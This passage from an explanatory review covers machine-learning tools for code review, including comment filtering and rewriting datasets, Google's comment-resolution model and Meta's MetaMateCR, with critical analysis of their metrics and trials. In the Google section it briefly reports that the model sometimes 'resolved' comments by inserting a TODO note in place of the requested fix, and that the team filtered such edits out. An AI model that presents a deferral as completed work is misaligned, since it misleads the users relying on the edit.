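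The effect also appeared in CodeT5, the model on which CodeReviewer is based. CodeT5 had no pre-training on reviews, but when trained on the 39,625 filtered comments it scored 5.67, almost as much as CodeReviewer trained on the unfiltered data.

For the two ratings in the table, members of the research team scored the models' comments on 100 changes without knowing which model had generated each one. In one case, the human reviewer had asked for a variable name in camelCase (as in `previousRef`). The model trained on the original data generated "What is the purpose of this line?", while the one trained on GPT-3.5's selection generated a clearly more helpful comment, "Please rename `$prev_ref` to `$previousRef`."

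The ratings measure a narrow kind of quality. The informativeness scale gives low marks to requests for clarification, which the filter removes, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The relevance scale measures how explicitly a comment points to a place in the code. Nobody rated whether the comments were correct, and Liu and colleagues warn that the models may invent names that don't exist in the code. The experiment shows that filtering makes a model's comments more specific, which is useful, but not that it makes them more accurate.

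### Weighting by the reviewer's experience

Filtering treats every comment as either good or useless. In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) keep all the comments but give some more weight than others. They assume that people who know a project write better reviews, which fits Bosu and colleagues' finding about reviewers who already knew a file.

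Ordinary training counts the model's error on every comment equally. Lin and colleagues weight each error in proportion to the reviewer's experience score, so a comment from a reviewer with a score of 0.3 has three times the influence of one from a reviewer with 0.1. The scores measure the reviewer's share of the project's past work, with separate scores for writing and reviewing code. The team calculated them for the whole project, for its subsystems and for single packages (small groups of related files). An earlier version of the method repeated the comments of reviewers whose share was above 5%, an arbitrary cut-off that weighting avoids.

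Two of the paper's examples show the difference that reviewer experience is meant to capture. A reviewer who scored 0.37 for reviewing and 0.33 for writing code in a package noticed that a line would crash if it received an empty value. Another, with scores close to zero, thought a dot would look better than a semicolon in some messages. Both comments request a clear change, so a noise filter should keep both, but the reviewers' experience gives some indication of which one matters more.

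The weighted models did better than the original CodeReviewer on most measures. They produced 29% more applicable comments, 56% more suggestions and 71% fewer confused questions. They also identified 129% more functional problems, meaning faults in how the code works. BLEU rose by only 5%, so measuring it alone would have missed most of the improvement. CodeReviewer's comments were weak to begin with, however, so the largest relative gains may be modest in absolute terms.

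The best results came from using code-writing and reviewing experience separately at the package level. That makes sense, because someone can know one part of a large project well and another hardly at all.

A reviewer's experience only roughly predicts the quality of any one comment. Experienced reviewers also write comments like "same here". They may write more context-dependent comments than newcomers because they know more about the rest of the project, and weighting by experience would then give extra influence to comments that the model can't learn from the diff. The improvement suggests that weighting helps despite this. Filtering the comments first and then weighting the remaining ones might work better than either method alone.

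### Rewriting comments

In 2025, Ben Sghaier and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the comments. They used Llama 3.1 70B to score all 176,613 comments in their copy of the CodeReviewer data for relevance, clarity and conciseness, on scales from 1 to 10. They dropped the 5,895 comments that scored below 4 for relevance, such as "This is gross". The same model then rewrote the rest to be clear, concise and polite, with instructions not to change their meaning. The team named the resulting dataset CuRev.

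They removed only 3% of the comments, although between a third and a half would have failed the audits. Most of the noise is therefore probably still in the dataset, but more clearly worded. Rewriting a comment doesn't change the fact that it is a question, or give a model the context that the diff lacks.

The new comments scored higher for clarity and conciseness, but the same model wrote and scored them. Before scoring a comment, the model wrote its own ideal review of the same change, which it could then use as a reference, so a human comment that makes an unexpected point might lose marks for it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the original scores by hand and mostly agreed with the model. A follow-up paper, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026), compared the model's scores with those of two other models. The correlations were about 0.6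 for relevance, 0.5 for clarity and only 0.34 for conciseness, which is less reassuring than the paper suggests.

To test whether rewritten comments are easier to learn, Ben Sghaier and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a DeepSeek coding model on the original comments and another on the rewritten ones. BLEU rose from 7.71 to 11.26, a much larger gain than filtering produced, but the first copy was scored against human comments and the second against rewritten ones. Rewritten comments are much easier to match, since 126,340 of the 170,718 begin with "consider". The 2026 paper acknowledges that this repetition may have inflated the score.

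A fairer test is whether the rewritten comments help a model reproduce the human author's edit, because the correct answer is then the same for every version of the comment. Out of 20,000 examples, the DeepSeek model matched the human's edit exactly in 408 (2.0%) with the original comments and 445 (2.2%) with the rewritten ones. CodeBLEU, which measures partial similarity between the edits, rose more, from 0.36 to 0.44. The larger model had the diff as input when it rewrote the comments, so part of the gain may come from details that the reviewer left out and the model inferred from the code.

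The 2026 paper tries to fix the monotony with a new dataset, CuRev+, which keeps 92,894 comments as the reviewers wrote them and rewrites only the 77,824 that scored badly. For each rewrite, the model is given ten randomly chosen good comments as examples of style. Only 10,797 comments in CuRev+ start with "consider", and openings such as "can we" and "should we" are common again. BLEU dropped slightly to 11.05 while exact matches rose to 463, so changing fewer comments did no harm and may have helped.

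The standard for a good comment in CuRev+ is very different from the one in the audits. CuRev+ keeps "Why was this change made?" unaltered as a high-quality comment, presumably because it is short, clear and polite, but Liu and colleagues would call it noisy.

The more a model adds when it rewrites a comment, the less the comment counts as evidence of what the human reviewer thought. When a reviewer wrote that a "package" modifier would be better as "private", the CuRev version asked for the same change, but the model added the reason "for consistency and encapsulation". A system trained on many such comments will learn to give reasons that no reviewer gave.

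Cleaning sometimes changes the reviewer's request too. One reviewer asked, with some swearing, whether an invalid ID should be −1 or 0. The CuRev version is an instruction to return 0 instead of −1, while the CuRev+ version is a request for something more explicit than either number, or for an exception (an error that interrupts the program). These instructions conflict, and the reviewer gave neither. Across the dataset, the share of comments that the model classed as prescriptive rose from 62.6% to 90.2% in CuRev, so the rewriting probably turned many questions and observations into instructions.

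Rewriting a comment preserves the place in the code where someone saw a reason to comment and, usually, the subject of the comment. Rewritten comments are therefore still useful for training a tool to write readable reviews. They are much weaker evidence of how firmly reviewers held an opinion or what they would have accepted, because rewriting makes tentative comments sound confident. Researchers could reduce this problem by rewriting only comments that led to an edit and rejecting any new version that doesn't describe that edit. They could also ask developers which version they would rather receive, a study that Ben Sghaier and colleagues leave for future work.

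## Google's model for resolving reviewer comments

Google has tried to find out with its own staff whether code authors want a model's edits during a review, since tests on old reviews can only show whether a model reproduces past edits. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes a comment resolution model that went into use across the company. It reports that code authors resolved 7.5% of reviewers' comments by applying one of the model's edits. This model only carries out requests that people have made, whereas Google's AutoCommenter, presented in *AI-assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Industrial Code Review* (Salawa, Budiselic and colleagues, 2024), writes its own comments.

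Google automated this task to save developers' time. Its developers typically spend about 60 minutes of active work on a change between sending it for review and submitting it, and the time needed to address comments grows almost in proportion to their number.

### From comment to edit

The model's input is the text of the file as the reviewer saw it, with the reviewer's remark inserted as a code comment. The instruction "Please fix the code-review comments." appears at the top. If the file is too long, the system drops the lines farthest from the comment. The model outputs an edit in a format much like a diff.

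The paper's example is in the C++ language. One line of the submitted code stores the value "false" at a memory address held in a variable, whose long name is shortened here to `flag`. If the variable is a null pointer, meaning it holds no valid address, the program will probably crash. The reviewer asked for a check, and the model receives the request directly above the line:

```cpp
// check if flag is nullptr before assigning it
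*flag = false;
```

The desired output removes the line and puts it back inside a condition:

```diff
- *flag = false;
+ if (flag != nullptr) {
+   *flag = false;
+ }
```

In the review itself, the author made this edit, replied "Done." and marked the thread resolved.

Placing the comment in the code shows the model where the reviewer was looking, without line numbers. The same format works for other tasks, because an error message from the compiler (the program that translates code into a form the computer can run) can replace the comment. Google used this format in a framework called DIDACT to train one model on many programming tasks. The company's internal systems keep a copy of a file every time the editor saves it, typically every 30 seconds, so they record how code changes between reviews as well as during them. The model learned to predict the next edit, rename variables, repair code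 that wouldn't build, and predict where reviewers would comment and what they would write.

This pre-training used over 3 billion examples, of which about 60 million, or 2%, came from code review. The 60 million included automated comments and remarks about whole files or whole changes, but for fine-tuning the team used only comments that people had attached to particular lines. Even so, Google had far more review data than Li and colleagues had for CodeReviewer, and it came from a single company with shared coding rules.

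### How confident the model has to be

The model can produce an edit for any comment, but Google shows only edits whose probability is above a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the team ran the model on a few months of reviews held out from training and compared its edits with those the code authors made. They looked for the probability above which the share of correct edits met a target precision, say 70%. Recall at that target is the number of correct edits above the cut-off divided by the total number of comments in the test, including those for which the model offers no edit.

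With invented numbers for 1,000 old comments, the trade-off might look like this:

| Target precision | Edits shown | Correct edits | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 21% |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 30% |
| 40% | 850 | 340 | 34% |

In this example, lowering the target from 70% to 50% doubles the number of edits shown, but only 90 of the 300 extra edits are correct. The target is the average accuracy of all the edits shown, so the extra edits are less accurate than the new target.

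Google started with a target precision of 70%, which early users found too cautious. When the team lowered the target to 50%, recall rose, and neither the share of edits that users accepted nor their ratings fell. One likely reason is that the offline test counts an edit as correct only if it exactly matches the author's, so some of the "incorrect" edits were probably good. The team lowered the target again, to 40%, after changing the interface so that reviewers could filter out edits before the author saw them. The team also set a separate probability cut-off for each programming language, because the same probability didn't correspond to the same precision in every language.

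Frömmgen and colleagues report a recall of over 66% at 50% precision, which is hard to reconcile with these definitions. Recall as they define it can't be higher than precision, because the model can't offer more edits than there are comments. A recall of 66% would mean that the model was right about two-thirds of all comments, so it would have reached 50% precision without a cut-off. In practice, only a third to a half of comments received a confident edit. The team may have used a different denominator or an easier set of comments. Frömmgen and Kharatyan had earlier reported 52%, which seems to be the share of comments that received an edit, right or wrong.

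### Choosing the training data

When the team trained only on comments that the code's author had accepted immediately with a single "Done." in reply, recall rose by more than 20%, the largest gain they report from any change to the data.

Unlike the filters that researchers have tried on the CodeReviewer data, this one ignores the comment's wording and relies on how the code's author reacted. Frömmgen and colleagues mention the question "does this field ever become null?" An author may respond by finding out that it does and adding a check. An audit of the wording alone might reject that comment because it is a question, but the "Done." filter would keep it, which is right for comment resolution.

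A bare "Done." shows that the author considered the matter settled, but not how they settled it. In *Code Review Responses*, a post on Google's testing blog, Nimmala (2026) advises authors to add an explanation when the edit doesn't make the answer obvious. In one recommended reply, the author writes "Done." and then explains why they kept the library the reviewer wanted to replace. A filter for a bare "Done." would rightly drop that thread, but would keep it if the author had left out the explanation. The filter would also drop good examples, such as a reply that lists the checks the author has added. It also removes every disputed request, so the model learns only from the uncontested part of review.

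Li and colleagues had excluded cases in which several comments led to one edit. Google's team tested a similar restriction. Training only on examples with a single comment did not improve the model, but using only such examples for testing did help. Programmers in early trials wanted a separate edit for each comment, so these test cases were closer to real use. They also led to more confident and more precise predictions, presumably because the team set the cut-off on the same kind of data. A company with a large archive may therefore only need to clean the test set carefully, and can leave examples with several comments in the training data.

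The team then added examples that presented other editing tasks as review comments. In some, they replaced a function or a test in a file with a comment asking the model to write it. In others, they took files that didn't compile and added a comment asking for a repair. They also collected cases in which a user of the live tool had rewritten the model's edit. These rewrites are especially valuable because they correct the model's own mistakes, which old reviews can't do.

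Frömmgen and colleagues don't report how much each of these additions helped. They say they wanted to release a useful product quickly, and carefully testing every change would have taken too long. The 20% gain from the "Done." filter may partly reflect an easier test, because they don't say whether they filtered the test examples too. Doubling the model's size raised recall by 25%, but even larger models did no better in offline tests.

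### Filtering the output

The team wrote rules to hide some common bad edits. One rule removes edits more than five lines from the comment. It reduced the share of previewed edits that users marked with a thumbs-down from 8.5% to 6.7%.

Another rule removes promises. The model sometimes "resolved" a comment by adding a note to the code that somebody should deal with the problem later. For the invented function that fails on an empty list, such an edit might be:

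```python
def average_score(scores):
    # TODO: handle an empty list
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The model probably learned this from authors who had done the same. It may be a fair compromise in a real review if the author and reviewer agree to postpone the work, but it is useless from a tool that is supposed to do the work, and users rated it poorly.

The model also deleted large blocks of code around some comments. Reviewers occasionally wanted this, but the team decided to hide every edit that only deletes code, because a bad one could make users lose trust in the tool. As a result, the tool doesn't help when a reviewer asks for the removal of an unused function, although this should be one of the easiest requests to carry out.

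### What authors and reviewers saw

In the trial of the first version, V1, the suggested edit appeared in a separate box from the comment, and authors opened only about 20% of the suggestions. The team moved a "Show ML edit" button into the comment's box. Frömmgen and colleagues say this raised the share to about 30% at launch, while Frömmgen and Kharatyan had put it at about 40%.

Authors often keep working while a reviewer reads their code, so a suggested edit may no longer fit the current version. The team added a window that shows the suggestion, the author's newer code and a merged version side by side, and authors then applied more of the suggested edits.

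The most frequent complaint in the V1 trial came from reviewers, who were uncomfortable with a model interpreting their comments and passing the result to the author before they had seen it. They worried mainly about teaching, because new engineers at Google often learn local conventions through code review. In V2, the reviewer sees the suggested edit while typing the comment and can reject it. Reviewers at first approved only about half of the edits, which suggests that the edits reaching authors were better than before.

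However, a reviewer who does nothing also lets the edit through, and the author then sees it marked as "Reviewed" even though nobody may have looked at it closely. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes how developers on one Google Cloud team began to click "Approve" reflexively when AI agents sent them a constant stream of small requests. The same could easily happen to a reviewer with twenty comments to write.

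V2 gives reviewers more control but only partly addresses their concern about teaching. An author who applies a finished edit doesn't need to look up the convention behind it. The author might still learn from a good example, perhaps faster than by searching for one. Frömmgen and colleagues don't report trying to measure this.

The reviewer's preview also has to be fast. V2 originally waited 1.5 seconds after the reviewer started typing before it requested an edit, and many reviewers had moved on by the time the edit appeared. When the team cut the delay to half a second and made the model respond faster, reviewers previewed 12% more edits and authors accepted 18% more. Server load doubled, which the team considered worthwhile.

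The model often needs very little text to suggest the right edit. In the null-pointer example, the comment's position and the words "check" and "null" were enough. Another reviewer had typed only "I believe the recommended way" when the model suggested the intended edit. Some reviewers who remembered that a suitable library existed, but not its name, found the name in the suggestion.

Reviewers also learned to reword their comments until they got the edit they wanted. This makes the tool more useful, but it complicates using the archive as training data. A comment reworded to suit the model, paired with the model's edit, is weaker evidence of how people review code than the exchanges Google started with. A later model trained on such pairs would partly imitate the earlier one.

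### The two deployment funnels

Google counted how many comments remained at each stage between the reviewer's comment and the applied edit. V1 ran for three months with half of the company's engineers. V2 had an eight-week trial with a smaller group and then replaced V1 for everyone.

| Stage | V1, % of all comments | V1, % of previous stage | V2, % of all comments | V2, % of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
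| Model has a confident edit | 34.3 | 34.3 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Reviewer lets it through | – | – | 33.1 | 63.6 |
| Author opens it | 10.7 | 31.3 | 10.7 | 34.5 |
| Author applies it | 4.9 | 45.6 | 7.5 | 69.5 |

The 33.1% for V2 must be a mistake. If reviewers let through 63.6% of the edits for 49.0% of comments, the result is 31.2%, and working backwards from the next row gives 31.0%. The error doesn't affect the final 7.5%.

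"All comments" here means comments by human reviewers. The live system also skips comments on whole files, comments on unsupported file types, purely informational comments that the reviewer has already resolved, and comments with an edit the reviewer attached by hand. Frömmgen and colleagues once call the V2 total "all eligible comments", so that total may exclude some of the skipped comments. If it does, the share of all reviewer comments is a little below 7.5%.

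Out of 1,000 comments, V1 had edits for 343, and authors applied 49 (14%) of them. V2 had edits for 490, and authors applied 75 (15%). Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from offering edits for more comments. V2's lower cut-off let in weaker edits, and the applied share would probably have fallen if reviewers hadn't used the new interface to remove many of them.

The row for opened edits is misleading because opening an edit means different things in the two versions. In V1, authors had to click to see anything. In V2, they automatically see a small preview and click only for the full edit, which comes with either an "Apply" button or a notice that it conflicts with newer code. Almost all of the edits that V2 authors opened but didn't apply had such a conflict, so the 69.5% in the last row is weak evidence of the edits' quality. The 24% of edits applied out of all those that reached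 authors is more informative, because authors presumably turned down many of the others after glancing at the preview.

The 7.5% figure also matches the best week after V2 reached the whole company. The weekly rate ranged from 5.4% to 7.5%, so the average must have been lower. The rate had reached 9.4% during the trial with a smaller group. The rate also differed by programming language, at 9.5% for Java, 7.5% for C++ and 7.1% for Python. The team had no firm explanation, but noted that Google uses these languages for different kinds of work, which attract different comments.

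### What the acceptance rate measures

Frömmgen and colleagues trusted the acceptance rate more than their offline tests, with good reason. The test cases came from older reviews, done without the tool and sometimes under different guidelines. The model's edits were scored on whether they matched what the code author had done at the time, even though a live user could accept a different edit. The team also checked the model by hand on about 100 selected examples, rating each edit as correct, incorrect or close. As the model improved, some of its edits were better than the answers the team had chosen, so the team began to keep several correct answers for one comment.

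The team had also hoped to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as training signals. Most people who applied an edit didn't click thumbs-up. Thumbs-down clicks were ambiguous, because some users meant that the edit was bad and others meant that the reviewer's comment was. The team concluded that the totals were fairly uninformative. This also weakens the evidence for the five-line rule, whose reported benefit was a drop in thumbs-down clicks. Bug reports were more useful because they included the code, the comment and the faulty edit, and sometimes an explanation. Edits that users had opened but not applied were too noisy to serve as test examples.

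An applied edit is clearer evidence than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but it can understate or overstate the tool's value. An author may use the idea behind an edit without applying it. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer was unsure how to improve a true-or-false label, and the model replaced it with a list of named values. The author didn't apply the edit, so it counts as a failure, even though it showed the author and reviewer what the reviewer's idea would look like in code.

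On the other hand, authors can apply edits that don't solve the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, cites Google's 7.5% and argues that applying an edit, closing a thread and repairing the fault are separate outcomes. Suppose a function should accept only positive quantities, and a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. An edit that rejects negative numbers fixes the reviewer's example but still allows zero. Alenezi tested such cases only on synthetic program histories, so nobody knows how common they are among the edits applied at Google. Google could find out by checking a sample of applied edits for later corrections.

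The claims about saved time are weaker still. Frömmgen and Kharatyan expected the tool to resolve hundreds of thousands of comments a year and save hundreds of thousands of hours. If the two numbers are similar, each applied edit saves about an hour, as long as an author typically spends on an entire review. That seems far too much for edits that are often a few lines long. They also announced a 12-week experiment to measure the effect on productivity, but the 2024 paper doesn't report the result. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), which describes a similar system at Meta, points out that Google asks reviewers to check the edits but doesn't quantify how this affects review time.

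### Google's later reports

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, June 2024) reports that code authors address over 8% of review comments with AI-based assistance. This appears to be Google's latest published figure. "Assistance" could cover more than applying a suggested edit, so the rise from 7.5% may not be a real improvement.

*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes Transform Code, a tool that edits code on request while a programmer is still writing it. The tool uses Google's Gemini models, which the team trained further on internal code in a way similar to the 2024 system. The models often failed to follow instructions, made unrelated edits and removed unfinished code. Tabachnyk and colleagues blame the training data, which consisted of code that had already passed review. A model trained on finished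 code tends to tidy up, which gets in the way when the programmer is still working on the code.

To correct this, volunteers rejected bad suggestions and recorded the edits they had wanted. The team checked the recordings by hand and fine-tuned the model on about 400 of them. In an experiment with randomly assigned users, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 55% to 63%. In an offline test, the number of edits in unrelated files fell from 13 to zero. The fine-tuning thus fixed a fault that the huge archive of reviewed code had probably helped cause. The same approach might work for comment resolution, although there may be less to correct because code under review is usually closer to finished.

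Transform Code eventually reached an acceptance rate of 68%, but this can't be compared with the 7.5% for review comments. The 68% counts only suggestions that programmers had asked for, while the 7.5% also counts every comment for which the model made no suggestion. Tabachnyk and colleagues also estimate that programmers who adopted Transform Code submitted 17.5% more changes a month. They compared people who had chosen to use the tool with people who hadn't, and acknowledge that differences in the work could explain part of the gap.

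Engineers' work at Google has changed a great deal since the comment resolution results. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* analyses 1,110 survey answers from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025, and code review was among the four uses of AI they mentioned most. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the share was 25% in 2024. An author who receives a comment today may hand it to the agent that wrote the code. The comments may be changing too. Boonstra reports that her team no longer makes small style requests about disposable code written by agents. If other teams do the same, a tool like Google's will receive fewer of the requests that are easiest to resolve, and its acceptance rate could fall even if the model gets better.

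## Meta's model for resolving reviewer comments

Like Google's tool, Meta's MetaMateCR suggests an edit in response to a human reviewer's comment. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues describe it in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*. Meta paid people to read the training examples, whereas Google's team chose examples based on code authors' replies, keeping threads that ended in a single "Done." In early 2025, code authors applied MetaMateCR's edits for 19.7% of the comments that a classifier had judged to need an edit. Meta's team also ran two randomized trials of how the suggestions affect reviewers' time.

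### Choosing the training pairs

The team took a random sample of comment-edit pairs from Meta's review archive and excluded changes that had failed an automated check, which left 5,000 pairs. Two experts judged whether each comment called for an edit, whether the request was clear, and whether the author's edit did what the reviewer asked. They kept 2,900 pairs, or 58%.

When an author had addressed several comments in one upload, the annotators also picked out the code that resolved the comment they were labeling. In the invented exchange, where one upload renamed the function and added the check for an empty list, an annotator could pair the request for None with the check alone. Li and colleagues had dropped such cases from the CodeReviewer data.

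Meta trained a first model on the 2,900 pairs. To get more data, it hired contract workers with coding experience. Over 14 weeks, an average of seven annotators brought the total to 18,000 pairs, each adding only about 30 per working day.

The team then fine-tuned a small model from Llama, Meta's family of language models, on 7,500 of the human labels to sort pairs into fit and unfit. On 700 other labelled pairs, the classifier had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.75. It added 46,000 pairs in less than a day, bringing the total to 64,000.

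At a precision of 0.88, about 5,500 of the 46,000 added pairs (12%) would be unfit. This assumes that the new pairs resembled the 700 test pairs and that the annotators labelled those correctly. Because the test was small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4,000 to 7,000.

Given its precision and recall, the classifier's 79% accuracy implies that about 60% of the test pairs were fit. A random selection of 46,000 pairs would therefore have included about 18,000 unfit ones, so the classifier removed most of the unfit pairs. It also rejected a quarter of the fit pairs, but Meta's archive is large enough to replace them easily.

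The team drew the 700 test pairs at random from the 18,000, so, given the 60% figure, the annotators had probably rejected about 7,000 of the 18,000. Maddila and colleagues still count all 18,000 towards the 64,000 pairs in the training set. If they left the rejected pairs out of training, as seems likely, the model learned from about 57,000.

### The offline test

The team compared three models on 206 pairs that senior engineers had checked in the same way. One was GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model not trained on Meta's internal code. The other two were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama that Meta had trained further on its own code and then fine-tuned, one on the 2,900 pairs and the other on the 64,000.

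Each model received the whole file, the comment and the lines it referred to.

| Model | Exact match | Matches out of 206 | Approximate 95% range | Edits the system could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 122 | 52–66% | 201 |
| Small-data model | 63.1% | 130 | 56–69% | 200 |
| Large-data model | 68.0% | 140 | 61–74% | 205 |

The ranges show the sampling error in each score, and they overlap heavily. Because all three models took the same test, a better comparison would count how often one model matched an edit that another missed, but Maddila and colleagues don't report these counts. Suppose the large-data model matched 30 edits that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o matched 12 that the large-data model missed. That gap of 18 would be unlikely to be chance. But if the large-data model matched 25 edits that the small-data model missed, and missed 15 that the small-data model matched,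 the gap of ten could well be chance.

The test also doesn't isolate the effect of more data. The large-data model could process up to 128,000 tokens at once, compared with 16,000 for the small-data model, which may have helped with long files. The large-data model also made fewer mistakes, such as wrong line numbers, that stopped the system from applying its edits. That could account for up to five of its ten extra matches.

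Both fine-tuned models may have had another advantage over GPT-4o. Meta had trained them on its internal code, which could include the merged versions of the test files, and Maddila and colleagues don't mention removing those files.

### Why exact match is too strict

Suppose a reviewer asks for a default size of 10 in case the settings don't include one. In Hack, a programming language that Meta developed from PHP, the author could write either of these edits:

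```php
// Edit 1
if (!C\contains_key($settings, 'size')) {
  $settings['size'] = 10;
}

// Edit 2
$settings['size'] = $settings['size'] ?? 10;
```

The two edits give the same result unless the settings already contain a null size, which only Edit 2 replaces. If the reviewer had only missing sizes in mind, both edits are correct. But if the human author chose Edit 2, a model that wrote Edit 1 would get no credit.

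Maddila and colleagues show a similar case in which the three models wrote different edits. GPT-4o used an outdated PHP function, the small-data model used the Hack function in Edit 1, and the large-data model used the shorter `??` form. The researchers call GPT-4o's edit functionally correct.

The team therefore treats exact match as a lower bound on accuracy. This is reasonable here because engineers had checked that the human edits did what the reviewers asked. It is less safe for the CodeReviewer data, where some human edits ignore the comment.

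Part of the fine-tuned models' lead may thus come from learning Meta's preferred style in training. That is useful, since a reviewer might well reject an outdated function. But GPT-4o had only one attempt and no examples in its prompt. Telling it to use modern Hack functions might have closed some of the gap with much less work than 14 weeks of annotation.

The scores are also weak evidence of how many live comments the model can resolve, because the engineers had removed unclear comments and wrong answers from the test. For the same reason, the paper's comparison of its 68% with the 30% that Li and colleagues reported for CodeReviewer isn't very informative.

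### From comment to applied edit

In production, MetaMateCR covers comments in two of Meta's largest codebases and four programming languages. GPT-4o first separates actionable comments, which call for an edit, from others, such as general discussion. In a test on 240 hand-labelled comments, 81% of those it classified as actionable actually were, and it found 92% of the actionable ones.

MetaMateCR then generates an edit for each actionable comment. Meta's automated systems build the edited code, run the relevant tests and use linters, which look for likely errors and poor style. The author sees the edit if it passes every check or if the reviewer has explicitly approved it.

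Google decides which edits to show mainly by its model's confidence. Meta's checks are more objective, because code that doesn't build is certainly faulty, whereas low confidence only suggests a problem. But an edit can pass all the checks without doing what the reviewer asked. If the model's edit for "Can we return None instead?" only renamed a variable, the code would still build, and the tests would pass unless one of them covered an empty list.

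Meta counts a suggested edit as applied if the author clicks "Accept" or if the committed code contains exactly the suggested text at the same line numbers. The team added the second rule after finding that developers often copied edits into their own editors. This rule misses copied code that the author later moved or changed. It could also count a short fix that the author would have typed anyway.

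The table shows results from four periods between October 2024 and March 2025. The share of actionable comments for which an edit was shown is calculated from the two application rates.

| Period | Model | Edit shown, % of actionable comments | Applied, % of edits shown | Applied, % of actionable comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, Oct–Nov | GPT-4o | 54 | 19.90 | 10.71 |
| Second trial, Nov–Dec | GPT-4o | 50 | 21.27 | 10.53 |
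| Full release, Dec–Jan | Small-data model | 59 | 27.55 | 16.13 |
| Full release, Feb–Mar | Large-data model | 69 | 28.74 | 19.75 |

Maddila and colleagues report the large-data model's gain over GPT-4o as both 9.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The first figure is the difference between 19.75% and the 10.53% in the second trial. The second comes from the introduction and roughly fits the statement there that authors accepted GPT-4o's edits 13% of the time. That 13% doesn't appear in the production results, so 9.2 is the better-supported figure.

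Even the 9.2-point gain may not be due entirely to the better model. The team released each new model to everyone as soon as it was ready, so no comparison group kept using GPT-4o. The statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the gain, but developers may have become used to the tool or received different kinds of comments in February than in December.

The large-data model improved on the small-data model mostly by showing more edits. The share of actionable comments with an edit shown rose from 59% to 69%, probably because more of the large-data model's edits passed the automated checks. Code authors applied only a slightly larger share of the edits they saw, and that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.054). Maddila and colleagues suspect that the two models showed a similar number of edits, but this is inconsistent with the rates they report.

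### What the edits cost reviewers

Before releasing the fine-tuned models, Meta tested the tool with GPT-4o in two randomized trials that compared reviews with and without suggested edits. In the first trial, both authors and reviewers saw the edits. Changes with suggested edits spent 5.5% longer in review (p = 0.029), and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them (p well below 0.001). The median review at Meta takes about 2.5 hours, so a 5.5% increase is roughly eight minutes.

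The team withdrew the feature and investigated. Reviews took longer when the tool displayed more edits, even if the reviewer neither accepted nor rejected any. Reviewers said they felt they had to check the AI's code before approving the change, so the tool, which was meant to save the author work, gave reviewers more code to review.

In the second trial, the team collapsed the edits for reviewers, who saw them only if they opened them. Time in review was 0.42% longer than without the tool (p = 0.86), and viewing time was 1.24% longer (p = 0.66). Neither difference was statistically significant.

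The second trial's results are encouraging, but they don't prove the problem was gone. The p-value for time in review implies a plausible range from about 4% shorter to 5% longer, and the upper end is almost as large as the increase in the first trial. The range for viewing time extends to almost 7% longer. The reviewers' explanation, which fits the results of both trials, supports hiding the edits as much as the second trial's results do.

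Hiding the edits seems to have made little difference to authors. They applied edits for 10.71% of actionable comments in the first trial and 10.53% in the second, so the reviewers' extra checking does not appear to have made authors more likely to use the edits.

Neither trial showed that the tool saved time overall. The time from publishing a change to closing it, which includes the author's work on the comments, was 3.0% longer in the first trial (p = 0.095) and 0.26% longer in the second (p = 0.67). The trials could have missed a small saving, since authors applied GPT-4o's edits for only about a tenth of actionable comments. The later models might save more time, but the team tracked them without a control group and reports only that review times didn't get worse.

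*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the rapid growth of AI-generated code is putting direct pressure on Meta's review capacity. Any added work for reviewers is therefore becoming harder to absorb.

### Comparing Meta with Google

Google's "Done." filter takes much less work than annotation, but Meta's annotators could check whether each edit did what the comment asked, and Meta then used the classifier to extend their judgments to a much larger set. Frömmgen and Kharatyan mention that Google also experimented with classifiers, based on a small curated dataset, to clean its training data, but they don't give the results. Nobody has trained the same model on pairs chosen by each method, so it isn't clear which works better.

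A company with fewer reviews than Google could reasonably start with Meta's approach. The first 2,900 pairs were enough to train a model whose edits authors applied more often than GPT-4o's, although the extra training on Meta's code may also have helped. But general models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so a company starting now should first check whether it needs to fine-tune one.

Meta's rate of 19.7% and Google's of 7.5% have different denominators. Frömmgen and colleagues at Google divide applied edits by all, or nearly all, comments from human reviewers. Meta divides by the comments classified as actionable by its model, in the codebases and languages the tool covers. If 38% of the covered comments were actionable, Meta's rate for all covered comments would equal Google's. It would be 9.9% if half were actionable and 4.9% if a quarter were. Maddila and colleagues don't report the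 actual share. The experts' figure of 58% can't be used instead, because they judged only comments that an edit had followed.

Maddila and colleagues attempt a closer comparison. Code authors at Google applied 15% of the edits in which the model was confident, while those at Meta applied edits for 19% of actionable comments. Google's code authors also applied about 22% of the edits that reviewers had let through, compared with 28% of the edits shown at Meta. But the 15% and 19% have different denominators. Google's confidence cut-off removes comments that are difficult for its model, while Meta's denominator still includes comments for which the model failed to write a usable edit. Meta also counts edits that code authors appear to have copied by hand.

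The paper doesn't claim that Meta's model is better, and the two rates can't be used to rank the models. A fair test would give both models the same comments and show their edits to authors in the same way.

The more useful disagreement is about whether reviewers should see the edit. Google shows it to them while they are writing the comment, and Meta hides it. Meta's first trial suggests that Google's design may take up reviewers' time, but the trial didn't test that design. A reviewer who sees an edit while typing still has the problem in mind and can reword the comment, which may be easier than checking the edit later. Google could settle the question with a trial like Meta's.

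### Other companies' figures

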